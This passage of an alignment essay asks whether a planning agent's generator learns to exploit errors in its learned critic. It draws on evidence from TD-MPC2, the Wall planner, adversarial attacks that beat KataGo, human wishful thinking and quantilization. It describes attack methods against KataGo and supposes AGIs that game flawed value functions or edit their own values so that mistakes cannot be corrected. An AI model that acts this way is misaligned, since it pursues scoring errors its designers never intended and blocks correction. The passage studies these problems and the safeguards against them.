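Here Q is the average result of the lines that began with this move, π is the move's prior probability, N is the number of lines tried so far from this situation, and m is the number of those that began with this move. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly. Suppose the usual move is worth 0.5, an odd move has a prior probability of 0.001, and an untried move counts as 0. Then the search follows about 44,000 lines before it first tries the odd move. If the prior gave both moves the same probability, the search would try the odd one on its third line. However absurd the value network's score for the result of the odd move would be, it has no effect until the search tries that move.

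MuZero is therefore rather like the optimist's image generator, which produces mostly natural pictures for a flawed detector to choose from. MuZero's prior keeps the search among plans that the learned parts can evaluate. Training the prior to copy the search's choices didn't fill it with exploits either, since the full MuZero, with its value network, did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training. MuZero was playing real games the whole time, and the rewards from those games helped train its value network.

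The tests without the prior are weaker evidence about the critic. In these tests, He and colleagues isolated the world-model by replacing the value network's scores with the results of random play inside the model. They also measured both overestimates and underestimates, so they didn't show that the failed searches chose plans with inflated scores.

### Errors that the agent never acts on

TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots, and it resembles the pessimist's ActorCriticBot because its actor learns by following the slopes of the critic's score. But the actor rarely controls the robot. A planner takes the actor's proposals along with many random ones, runs each through the world-model for H steps, and scores it by

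predicted reward over the H steps + γ^H V(s_H)

where V(s_H) is the critic's score for the situation at the end. With H at 3 and γ at 0.9, the critic's score still has 73 per cent of its full weight. The planner improves its proposals over several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the result, and the planner starts again.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's scores with the reward the actor earned over 100 attempts when it controlled the robot by itself. The scores were 15 per cent too high for a hopping robot with four controls and 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746 per cent too high when it had to slide and 2,159 per cent too high when it had to run. The errors showed no sign of shrinking to zero with more training.

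An agent that acts on its overrated options should soon discover that they are overrated, but in TD-MPC2 the planner prevents this. The actor comes to favour an action because the critic overrates it, and the critic then uses its own score for that action as a training target. But the planner looks a few steps ahead, finds a better action and takes that instead, so the agent never tries the overrated action and never gets the reward that would correct its score.

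Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. When the planning agent starts from the left, it can foresee a reward of 10 and always takes it, so it never visits another end point that the critic overrates. When it starts from the right, it has to rely on the critic's score for that end point and goes the wrong way. An agent without a planner would have gone straight to the overrated end point and corrected the error on its first attempt. Good foresight can therefore preserve a critic's errors, and a brain-like agent would be prone to the same problem because it considers many more thoughts than it acts on.

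To test this explanation, they changed the actor's training so that it was also rewarded for staying close to the actions that the planner had chosen in the past. The overestimates shrank in all four tasks, and the average score on a set of 14 humanoid tasks more than doubled. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, give scores for both agents on three of the four tasks:

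| Task | Controls | How far TD-MPC2's critic overestimates | TD-MPC2's score | Score with the changed actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% | 394 | 899 |
| Humanoid, sliding | 61 | 746% | 210 | 902 |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% | 196 | 852 |

Lin and colleagues also tested a version in which the actor only copied the planner's past actions and learned nothing from the critic. On the two tasks where they tried it, the trotting dog and the running humanoid, it did almost as well as the version whose actor followed the critic's slopes, so the actor gained little there from following them. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the pessimist's claim that training an actor on a critic's scores teaches it the critic's mistakes.

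This evidence isn't conclusive. The percentages compare the critic's scores with what the actor would earn alone. The planner usually does better than the actor, so the scores were closer to what the whole agent would earn. Inflated scores also don't explain every failure. On the harder of two balancing tasks, Boyalakuntla and colleagues report that TD-MPC2 scored 102 and the agent with the changed actor scored 98. Their own agent, which has three further changes, averaged 387, but its results varied enormously between training runs.

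Critics can also score good behaviour too low. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2's critic scored the actions of a stronger agent, BMPC, as it controlled a running dog, and the scores were too low. When TD-MPC2 was trained without its planner, its critic gave nearly the same score to every attempt, good or bad. The critic trained with the planner made much smaller errors. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), which introduced BMPC, attributes part of the problem to the critic estimating how well the actor would do from some point onward, because the actor is weaker than the planner that uses the estimate. If a critic overrates what its own actor tends to do and underrates better behaviour that it has rarely seen, both errors favour the actor's existing behaviour.

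BMPC also plans again from situations in its memory and trains its actor to copy the new plans. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that the agent never carries out these plans, so the errors that the planner exploited may never be corrected. A brain-like agent would do something similar when it thought over past events and was reinforced for the thoughts that scored well. Evers and colleagues built an agent that averages the predictions of several world-models and can lower the scores of uncertain plans during this replanning. It matched BMPC's final results with 57 per cent fewer steps of real experience. But they made several changes at once, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from reducing exploitation.

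### Longer searches and worse plans

Researchers who build gradient-following planners, like the one in LeCun's proposed agent, treat misleading plans as a known problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that world-models usually learn from a fixed collection of expert behaviour, but the planner changes its actions only to improve the predicted result. It often arrives at action sequences unlike any in the collection, and the world-model then makes large errors that build up with each predicted step. The paper's first remedy is to run such sequences, correct them, and train the world-model on what happened.

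*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. A planner that follows gradients through both of a world model's inputs, the situation and the action, may find tiny changes to an imagined situation that greatly improve the prediction but that the agent could not bring about. The paper's planner therefore follows gradients through the actions only.

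Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner ends up with a misleading plan. Their planners use sampling, which researchers have considered fairly robust to errors in a world-model. The main planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted final situations are closest to a picture of the goal, and draws 300 more that resemble those. It repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current best plan after every round.

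In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door into another room. Its plans succeeded 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30, and 28 per cent after 60, while their predicted cost kept falling. The planner had a working plan at some point for 122 of the 148 problems, but by the last round it had replaced the working plan with a failing one in 64 of them. In every case where the two plans could be compared, the failing one had the lower predicted cost.

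The earlier table of search sizes predicted this rise and fall, and Tian and colleagues also measured its cause. In the noisy-critic example, half of any difference in score between two plans reflected a difference in true worth. In Wall, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost was real after 10 rounds, but only 44 per cent after 20, so by then most of the predicted difference between plans was error in the world-model.

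They traced most of the failures in Wall to a single mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The world-model therefore learned to underestimate movement, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After they retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plans succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Overlarge actions are the kind of shared feature that could make p rise quickly, although this planner started from scratch on each problem and had no habits to reinforce.

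Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world-model, task and planner, and the problem did not occur in all of them. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, and two of these had no such failures. When the agent in Wall could carry out a plan, look at the result and plan once more, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, which supports the view that contact with reality limits the damage. But its searches in that test also stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans had started to get worse.

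The predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones hardly better than a coin toss. A check that used other information worked better. A small network estimated what actions would lead from each predicted situation to the next, and the planner marked down plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success in Wall from 39 to 76 per cent.

These planners had no learned critic, so the errors came from the world-model alone. A brain-like agent would still be vulnerable to such errors, because its critic scores thoughts that the world-model helps to produce. Even an accurate critic would give a high score to a plan if the world-model wrongly predicted good consequences.

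### The cyclic groups that beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo is the strongest Go program that the public can download. One part of its network suggests moves, and another, the value head, estimates the chance of winning. As KataGo played against itself, the value head learned to predict who won, and the part that suggests moves learned to copy the results of a tree search. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of the game, unlike MuZero's.

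Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo whose weights were frozen. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing couldn't affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

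The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version. This attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won about 96 per cent of games. Training the attacker took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker was not a good Go player, since human amateurs could beat it.

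For most of these games, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a KataGo program. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. The value head was therefore badly wrong about a whole class of positions, not just a few unusual sequences of moves.

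KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker's win rate rose to 47 per cent with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later version of KataGo that had done more of the same practice. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one that most Go programs use, in case the network's structure was to blame. New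 attackers exploited rings against all three, even when the defending program searched far more than it needed to play at a very high level:

| Defending program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo after more practice on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

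The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the nine-round version, won 81 per cent of games against that version when it examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. After each round of defence, KataGo also beat the latest attacker in more than 95 per cent of games, but what it learned carried over poorly. To win, the next attacker needed only to change the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find these variations no harder to defend against than the original. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in one version, which an attacker could trick into giving away two stones for no reason.

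The correction to the noodle shop's score was supposed to spread to similar thoughts. In Go, training on examples fixed the exact error the attacker had exploited, but often left the same kind of error in slightly different positions.

### Why self-play missed the flaw

KataGo's training took more than 15,000 GPU-days and made it vastly better than any human player, but didn't reveal that it could lose this way. Many people had also played with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

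Tseng and colleagues ruled out the usual type of network as the cause and now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent that evaluates positions as it does. If one side builds a large ring, the value head will tend to rate it as safe whichever side is to move. The side that could capture the ring therefore tends not to try, and the value head is rarely trained on the losses that would correct it.

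The range of the scores may also have mattered. KataGo's value head predicts the chance of winning, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A losing position that it wrongly rates at 99 per cent scores no higher than a sound position with the same rating, so the error gave rings no advantage over sound positions. A critic that scores quantities may have no such cap, and the agent that counted Liemonds as diamonds could get a hundred times its usual score by making them.

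KataGo supports the optimist in the LessWrong exchange, because it played extremely well for years with a seriously flawed critic and didn't seek out the flaw. It also supports the pessimist, because its great skill didn't remove the flaw, and a search aimed at the flaw succeeded with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. Both are right, so it matters whether a thought generator is more like KataGo or more like the attacker.

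### A thought generator compared with the attacker

In some ways a thought generator is better placed to exploit errors than the attacker was. Its critic scores every thought, while the attacker had to finish a game to learn whether it had won. The generator also learns for as long as the agent runs, so its training would amount to far more than 14 per cent of the critic's.

But the attacker could not beat KataGo by playing well, so nearly every win came from one of KataGo's mistakes, and its training rewarded almost nothing except exploitation. A thought generator, by contrast, gets most of its high scores from thoughts that deserve them. If 1 high score in 1,000 goes to an exploit, the other 999 reinforce good habits. The pessimistic case depends on exploits producing much larger prediction errors than ordinary successes do, which can happen once the critic has learned to predict those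 successes.

The attacker also faced a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas a brain-like agent's critic keeps learning. During the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. At that ratio, a critic that got prompt and accurate feedback could probably keep up with a generator that found exploits one at a time. It would have more trouble with errors about actions that the agent considers but never takes, as in TD-MPC2.

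More search helped in Go but did harm in Wall. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when the original KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million. KataGo simulated moves using the real rules of Go, so looking further ahead could reveal the capture that its value head had missed. In Wall, more search did harm because the planner used an inaccurate learned model to look ahead. A brain-like agent also has to rely on a learned model. When it thinks harder about a plan, it might discover the flaw, as KataGo sometimes did, or find a version of the plan that its world-model predicts even less accurately.

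None of these studies tracked how often a generator proposes overrated plans as its training goes on, which is what the commenters were arguing about. TD-MPC2 comes closest, because its actor evidently learned to favour actions that its critic overrated. The problem may also grow with the number of things an agent can do, since the overestimate was 15 per cent with four controls and over 700 per cent with 61. But that comparison covers only four tasks, and the humanoid tasks were harder in other ways. Even 61 controls, or the 361 points on a Go board, are very few compared with the thoughts available to a person.

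All of these agents also received unusually reliable feedback for correcting their errors, because a Go game always ends with a known winner and a simulator always returns the true reward. A brain-like agent would often receive its reward late or not at all, so errors in its value function could last longer than they did in these experiments.

The attack on KataGo also required an opponent, which a brain-like agent planning by itself wouldn't have. An opponent can steer the game toward positions that KataGo would rarely reach on its own. In an agent planning alone, the thought generator would have to do the steering, and it would do so only if the intermediate thoughts also scored well enough to be kept.

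These experiments don't test Turner's argument about reflection, because none of the programs can consider whether its own scores are reliable, as a person can. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell even novice players how to defend against the ring attack. A person who hears about the trick can be careful around rings of any size without first losing a game to one. KataGo could learn only from training, and after many games that started from positions with rings, it still lost to new versions of the trick.

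## What human thinking shows

If Byrnes's model is roughly correct, the human brain, unlike those programs, is a working example of the whole design, and human mistakes are evidence about how a thought generator interacts with its critic. Everything in this section depends on that model, which Asterisk supports but calls "far from validated in its details".

### Seeing the harmless pattern

Wanting something needn't change what a person expects to happen. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says he can picture himself getting up as well as he can picture himself not getting up, and valence only affects which one he does. But in *Valence & Beliefs* he describes two ways valence can affect beliefs. The thought generator keeps thoughts with high valence and drops the others, so someone who dislikes where an argument is heading may stop following it. The world-model also takes valence as an input,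 so someone who likes a colleague may come to expect the colleague to be honest.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people believe what comforts them even when it earns them nothing. In their first experiment, 60 people saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Patches tilted in one direction were dangerous, because an electric shock followed them a third of the time, after a wait of up to eight seconds. Answers had no effect on the shock, but accurate ones earned money. People got 72.3 per cent of the harmless patches right and 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. The gap was about 2.5 percentage points for the easy and medium patches and about 8 for the hardest.

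Three online experiments with 1,054 people replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap was about 17 points with the same kind of patches, and 4 and 8 points with two other visual tasks. In a final experiment with 600 people, the bias appeared again for losses but not for gains, about which people tended to be pessimistic.

Engelmann and colleagues had modelled wishful thinking as a bargain, in which people accept some wrong answers in return for less anxiety. Their model puts the gap at

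2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is the chance of it after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much anxiety matters to the person. M is the bonus for accuracy, and λ is the mental burden of self-deception, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. Clearer evidence did reduce the gap, as the model predicted, but the model predicted the effects of money poorly. With the striped patches, raising the bonus from 10p to £8 left the gap at about 17 points, and raising the loss from 10p to £5 made no significant difference. Larger bonuses reduced the bias only in a dot-counting task, among people who worked harder and became more accurate.

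So the results look more like a thought generator that keeps the more comfortable of two thoughts when the evidence doesn't rule it out than one that searches for the most rewarding self-deception. The bias also did little harm to overall accuracy, because leaning toward the harmless answer makes people less accurate on dangerous patterns but more accurate on harmless ones. Under a standard model of such judgements, the average gap in the first four experiments would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. People might be less wishful if it did them more harm.

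The innate reward is probably at fault here, and the critic may have been right. Someone who expects no shock is more comfortable during the eight seconds, whether or not the belief is true. If the critic had simply overrated the harmless answer, shocks and losses should have corrected it, but Engelmann and colleagues found no change in the bias after people experienced them. This is weak evidence, because people don't learn much from one shock in a long session.

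Some behaviour that looks like wishful thinking involves no error in the critic or the innate reward. In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) had 20 people watch two moving dots, one after the other, and say which was faster. In the second half of the experiment, a correct answer earned 10 cents for one of the two choices and 1 cent for the other. People's answers shifted toward the better-paid choice, but the speed at which their eyes followed the dots did not. The shift was sensible, because someone who thinks the better-paid answer has even a 10 per cent chance of being right can expect to earn more by giving it.

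That explanation doesn't fit the shock experiment. Both correct answers paid the same, and people's confidence ratings, which also affected their pay, shifted along with their answers. But Wolf and colleagues found that motivation did bias how people saw ambiguous pictures, such as the duck-rabbit drawing, when they could choose where to look. A brain-like agent's generator would also choose where to look, so the agent might still collect one-sided evidence even if designers stopped the critic from altering the world-model directly.

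### Daydreams and strong artificial stimuli

The woman from the noodle shop is on a slow train, imagining that she owns a restaurant. The thought is pleasant, so it persists and leads to others about the menu and the queue outside. She doesn't act on it, and she gets no evidence of whether owning a restaurant would be as good as it seems.

The critic is the more likely source of the error in this case, because the steering subsystem mostly defers to it about restaurants and an inflated score can last. But the exploit only takes up some of her thinking time. For her to spend her savings as well, the idea would have to stay appealing when she thought about loans and fourteen-hour days, and those thoughts would probably score badly. An AGI with the same weakness would waste computing time on pleasant thoughts, and its developers would probably notice that it was getting little done.

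When an artificial object triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural object does, the error is in the innate reward. The standard example from the study of animal behaviour is a bird that neglects its own egg and tries to sit on an enormous model egg. The bird's hard-coded circuitry responds to size, and its ancestors' nests never contained anything that large. A critic that learned to give the model egg a high score would predict the bird's reward correctly. The same applies to the sugar and fat in the woman's dessert.

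Birds don't make enormous eggs, and most people didn't invent the desserts they find hard to resist. Food companies developed those desserts by trying many recipes and keeping the ones that sold. The companies are in the same position as the attacker that beat KataGo, because they can test one product after another on other people. A person's own thought generator rarely searches so hard for something that will trigger an instinct.

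### Why people rarely set out to fool themselves

Turner argues from cases like these that an agent's values don't have to withstand every possible input. People's values surely can't, and most people still manage to pursue what they care about. He compares two students with slightly different values. One cares more about grades and practises exam tricks, while the other cares more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a good physics book. Both will probably do well at school.

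He also imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of his anger. He can still act well even though his values fail badly in one situation, but as with Turner's reflective agents, this depends on knowing where they fail.

A plan must also be believable to the planner. A man who wants to be rich can enjoy imagining that he is, but his world-model learns from wrong predictions, and his next bank statement will show that he isn't. An exploit that depends on a false prediction therefore requires an error in the world-model as well as in the critic. The bias Engelmann and colleagues found was largest for the hardest patches, which suggests that such world-model errors are more likely when the evidence is poor.

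Requiring a thought to be believable does not protect against errors in the value function when the thought's prediction is correct and only its valuation is wrong. This was the case for the agent that valued forged notes as highly as real money.

### Fooling a monkey's neurons

Turner's argument works only if human values are fragile. If the brain were robust to every input, people's good behaviour would be little evidence of how an agent with a fragile critic would behave. Nobody has searched a human critic for its worst inputs, but researchers have run similar searches on vision.

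Tiny changes to a photograph can make an ordinary image-recognition network misidentify a dog. Engineers reduce the problem by training the network on such altered images, which is called adversarial training. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, compared these networks with a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each day for six days, they used a network model of the sites to work out which small changes to a photograph would alter each site's response the most. They then showed the monkey the altered photographs and updated the model with the responses.

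People detected the smallest changes only 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive to such changes as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. The sites could be more sensitive than this, because the model that designed the changes was imperfect. Guo and colleagues also made somewhat larger changes to pictures from categories that a site responded to weakly. The changed pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the categories they responded to most strongly.

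Individual neurons are therefore easier to fool than the steadiness of everyday vision suggests. Guo and colleagues propose that some later stage may correct the errors, or that monkeys' object recognition is less robust than it seems. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that variable neural responses may also add stability. Cortical neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and adding structured noise to artificial networks generally made them more robust. The benefit of noise may not carry over to brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that even adversarially trained networks represent images quite differently from monkey visual cortex.

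The step from vision to valuation is larger. The simplest critic would compute a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, so fooling it would mean shifting that sum. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues did this on a small scale in three monkeys (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025). Using barely visible changes to photographs, they shifted chosen combinations of about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex by an average of 2.7 times their normal spread. But that region has roughly ten million neurons, and a critic might draw on many of them. Gaziv and colleagues speculate that such images could also affect the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, but they didn't test this.

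A thought generator also has much coarser control than these researchers had. The woman can imagine a dog, but she can't adjust the image one pixel at a time. She combines familiar concepts, and her critic has been trained for years on similar combinations. An agent that used the gradient of its critic's score to adjust its own internal activity, as LeCun's might, would have much finer control than she does.

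Gaziv and colleagues' model also predicted that no single change would work on every photograph, so a computer had to design a new change for each one. If the same is true of valuation, these exploits would have little in common for a generator to learn and reuse. On balance, the vision experiments support Turner's view, since they suggest that brains work well in daily life even though a determined attacker can fool parts of them.

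### The plan to upload people

Turner has a harder time accounting for the pessimist's example of a person who tries to save lives by freezing people's heads so that a computer can later simulate them. The person believes the plan will work and isn't trying to feel good about a fake rescue, but they are applying their desire to save lives to a case far from anything that trained it.

Whether this is an exploit depends first on whose standard U represents. The plan is worth nothing for passing on genes, but it could be worth a great deal by the person's own standard if the uploaded minds are conscious and glad to be there. If the simulation only imitates them, the plan saves nobody, and the person would presumably want to know that before paying for it.

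Suppose the simulation only imitates people, so U is 0, and the critic gives the plan a score of 10. If chatting with an uploaded friend would feel just as good as chatting with a living one, the reward R is also 10. The critic has predicted the reward correctly, and the fault lies with innate circuitry that responds to a familiar face and voice on a screen. That isn't an exploit by the definition used here. If the conversations would feel hollow and bring a reward of only 2, the critic is wrong by 8. The plan is in a blind spot, and it is an exploit if the error made the person choose it. Either way, the first conversation may be decades away, so the person could spend a lifetime on the plan without any reward to correct the score.

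People who have had similar experiences of saving lives also disagree about uploading. Some look forward to it, and others think it would kill them. Experience of ordinary rescues evidently doesn't settle how the value of saving lives should extend to uploading. Designers who trained an AGI on ordinary rescues couldn't count on it to reach their own answer.

### From people to machines

People have had little opportunity to find rare exploits. At three thoughts a second for 16 hours a day, a person has about 3 billion thoughts in 50 years. Suppose there is an exploit that only 1 person in 100 finds in that time. An AGI that proposed exploits as often per thought, but thought a thousand times as fast, would have an 18 per cent chance of finding it each year. Among a hundred such AGIs, at least one would almost certainly find it within a year.

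If an AGI thought a thousand times faster than a person, the world would still respond at the same speed. A bowl of noodles would still take ten minutes to arrive, so the AGI would have a thousand times as many thoughts for each correction to its value function. In this respect it would be more like TD-MPC2, which considered many actions it never tried, than like a person, who soon finds out whether dinner is as good as expected.

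People also can't directly edit what they want. Drugs come closest, and addiction is a discouraging precedent, though it is better evidence about tampering with reward than about errors in the critic. An AGI might be able to edit its values directly. That would help an agent like the man with the holiday home, who could delete his anger and go on holiday. But an agent that counted Liemonds as diamonds could use the same ability to prevent that mistake from being corrected.

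Other people catch many of the bad plans that a person's own critic misses. A friend who hears about the restaurant may ask who will wash up. The friend's critic makes errors too, but it learned from different experiences, so the two are less likely to overrate the same plan. Copies of one AGI would share a critic and could all approve the same mistake, much as both sides overlooked the rings when KataGo played itself. Human groups can share errors as well, but most people already have friends who disagree with them in useful ways, while an AGI's developers would have to arrange for that kind of disagreement.

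Over many generations, natural selection has also removed some of the worst combinations of critic and reward in humans, because ancestors whose instincts led them into fatal mistakes left fewer descendants. The first brain-like AGI would not have gone through this selection.

Some differences between humans and AI could make motivated reasoning less of a problem for AI. Byrnes expects future AI to have motivated reasoning too, but thinks it may not matter very much. In a comment on *Valence & Beliefs*, Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, points out that developers could build AIs whose only innate drive is to do well in forecasting tournaments. Such an AI would have no motive to prefer a comfortable answer to an accurate one, unless the tournament's scoring rewarded it. But an AGI that also had to choose what to do would need a critic to evaluate its plans, and that critic could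 value the wrong outcome even if the AGI's forecasts were accurate.

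## Limiting what the generator proposes and how hard it searches

An AGI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has far more chances to come across an exploit. Its designers could try to offset this by making the generator propose exploits less often, or by making the agent compare fewer plans.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

The optimist on LessWrong wanted to limit both what the generator proposes and how hard it searches. In the face-detector example, the five highest-scoring pictures out of 10,000 should still be faces, because the image generator almost never produces the noise patterns that would score higher. An agent could choose its plans the same way, with a generator that has learned what ordinary plans look like and a critic that only picks among the generator's proposals. With a better generator, the agent has to compare fewer plans.

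Limiting what an AGI's thought generator proposes is harder than one of the optimist's examples makes it look. The generator in that example learned from FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, so it draws faces regardless of what the detector scores highly. An equivalent generator for an agent would have to learn only from sound plans. Designers would have to collect enough of those plans to cover the work they wanted the AGI to do.

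The pessimist measured this kind of search in bits. Choosing one candidate from 10,000 takes about 13 bits, because 2^13 is roughly 10,000. If it takes n bits to get a freak picture out of the generator, a search that uses fewer than n bits is fairly safe. The pessimist conceded that n might be very large.

But 13 bits may not be enough for an agent that is supposed to outdo people, so its designers would want to repeat the procedure, and its effects can accumulate over the rounds. Suppose an exploit has three unusual features, and the generator produces each one independently in 1 of every 10,000 plans. All three then occur together in one of every trillion plans. If every round starts afresh, the agent needs 100 million rounds to consider a trillion plans. But if each feature raises the score by itself, and each round modifies the last winner, the agent can collect all three in about four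 rounds.

The planner that did badly in the Wall task searched in this way. It kept 30 of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, which is about 3.3 bits of selection per round and 100 bits in total. Its plans started to get worse after about a third of the rounds. A brain-like agent also develops each thought from the one before, so its designers would have to limit selection over a whole train of thought.

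### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a more cautious rule, called quantilization, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designers choose a base distribution, which gives the ordinary probability of each action. The agent ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, which is the top 10 per cent if q is 0.1.

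Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never below zero. The agent discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest, so it picks each action with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most

(1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

which is 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the appeal of the method, since it can make a class of actions safe without anyone trusting a single action in it.

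In the earlier example with the noisy critic, 1 plan in 10,000 is an exploit, every exploit outscores every sound plan, and carrying out an exploit is worth −10.

| q | Harm rises by at most | Chance of picking an exploit | Mean worth of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.1% | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1% | 1.77 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 10% | 1.16 |
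| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 100% | −10 |

*Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, the agent fails completely once q is as small as the share of exploits.

Picking the best of 100 plans also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as before, so it has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But its mean worth in this example was 1.66, compared with 1.77 for the quantilizer. The reason, according to *When to use quantilization*, is that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score possible when designers limit how much more likely any action can become.

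The guarantee assumes that the critic may overlook harms but not benefits. Suppose 99 of every 100 ordinary plans do 1 unit of harm and the other does 99 units of good, and the critic misses both. On average, the ordinary plans do no net harm. But if the good plan scores badly, the quantilizer discards it, and every plan it picks does 1 unit of harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that when overlooked benefits can be unlimited but overlooked harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or maximizing the score. If the harms can be unlimited too, only copying has any guarantee. This last case might well apply to an AGI that could act freely in the world, because its plans could do enormous good or harm that nobody had thought to measure.

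Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, people demonstrated how to make a one-legged robot hop, but the reward measured how far the robot leaned forward. An agent trained on that reward leaned over and fell. Carey's quantilizers instead copied only the demonstrations with the highest rewards. On all three tasks they did better by the true standard than the agents that maximized the misleading reward, which supports the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximizing. Only the hopping task gave a reason to use a quantilizer instead of copying all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 hopped much better than the copying agent, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game.

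### Where the ordinary plans come from

Turner asks what the base distribution is supposed to be, and how anyone would set q so that the agent draws mostly from plans that produce real diamonds. He doubts that any q would work if the base distribution made all possible plans equally likely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, among other decision rules, in its argument about power-seeking. The choice of threshold is also unsettled. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has the designers supply it and leaves open when an agent could adjust it from experience.

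MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. An AI looking for ways to reduce cancer deaths would then be unlikely to give people some other fatal disease first, because people hardly ever do such things. But plans that lead to a cure are also rare. If 1 ordinary research plan in a billion would lead to a cure, the AI needs a q of around a billionth to have a good chance of choosing it, and the guarantee then allows harm to rise a billionfold. Finding the top billionth would also mean sampling billions of plans.

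A brain-like agent's own thought generator is a poor base distribution for a quantilizer, though it is the obvious choice. Training on the critic's scores might raise the rate p at which it proposes exploits from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If exploits still outscored everything else, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then pick one every time. Its guarantee would still hold, but the base distribution itself would have become harmful. Designers would need a second generator that is never trained on the critic's scores. They could build it from records of what people do, but those records contain few of the thoughts that led people to act.

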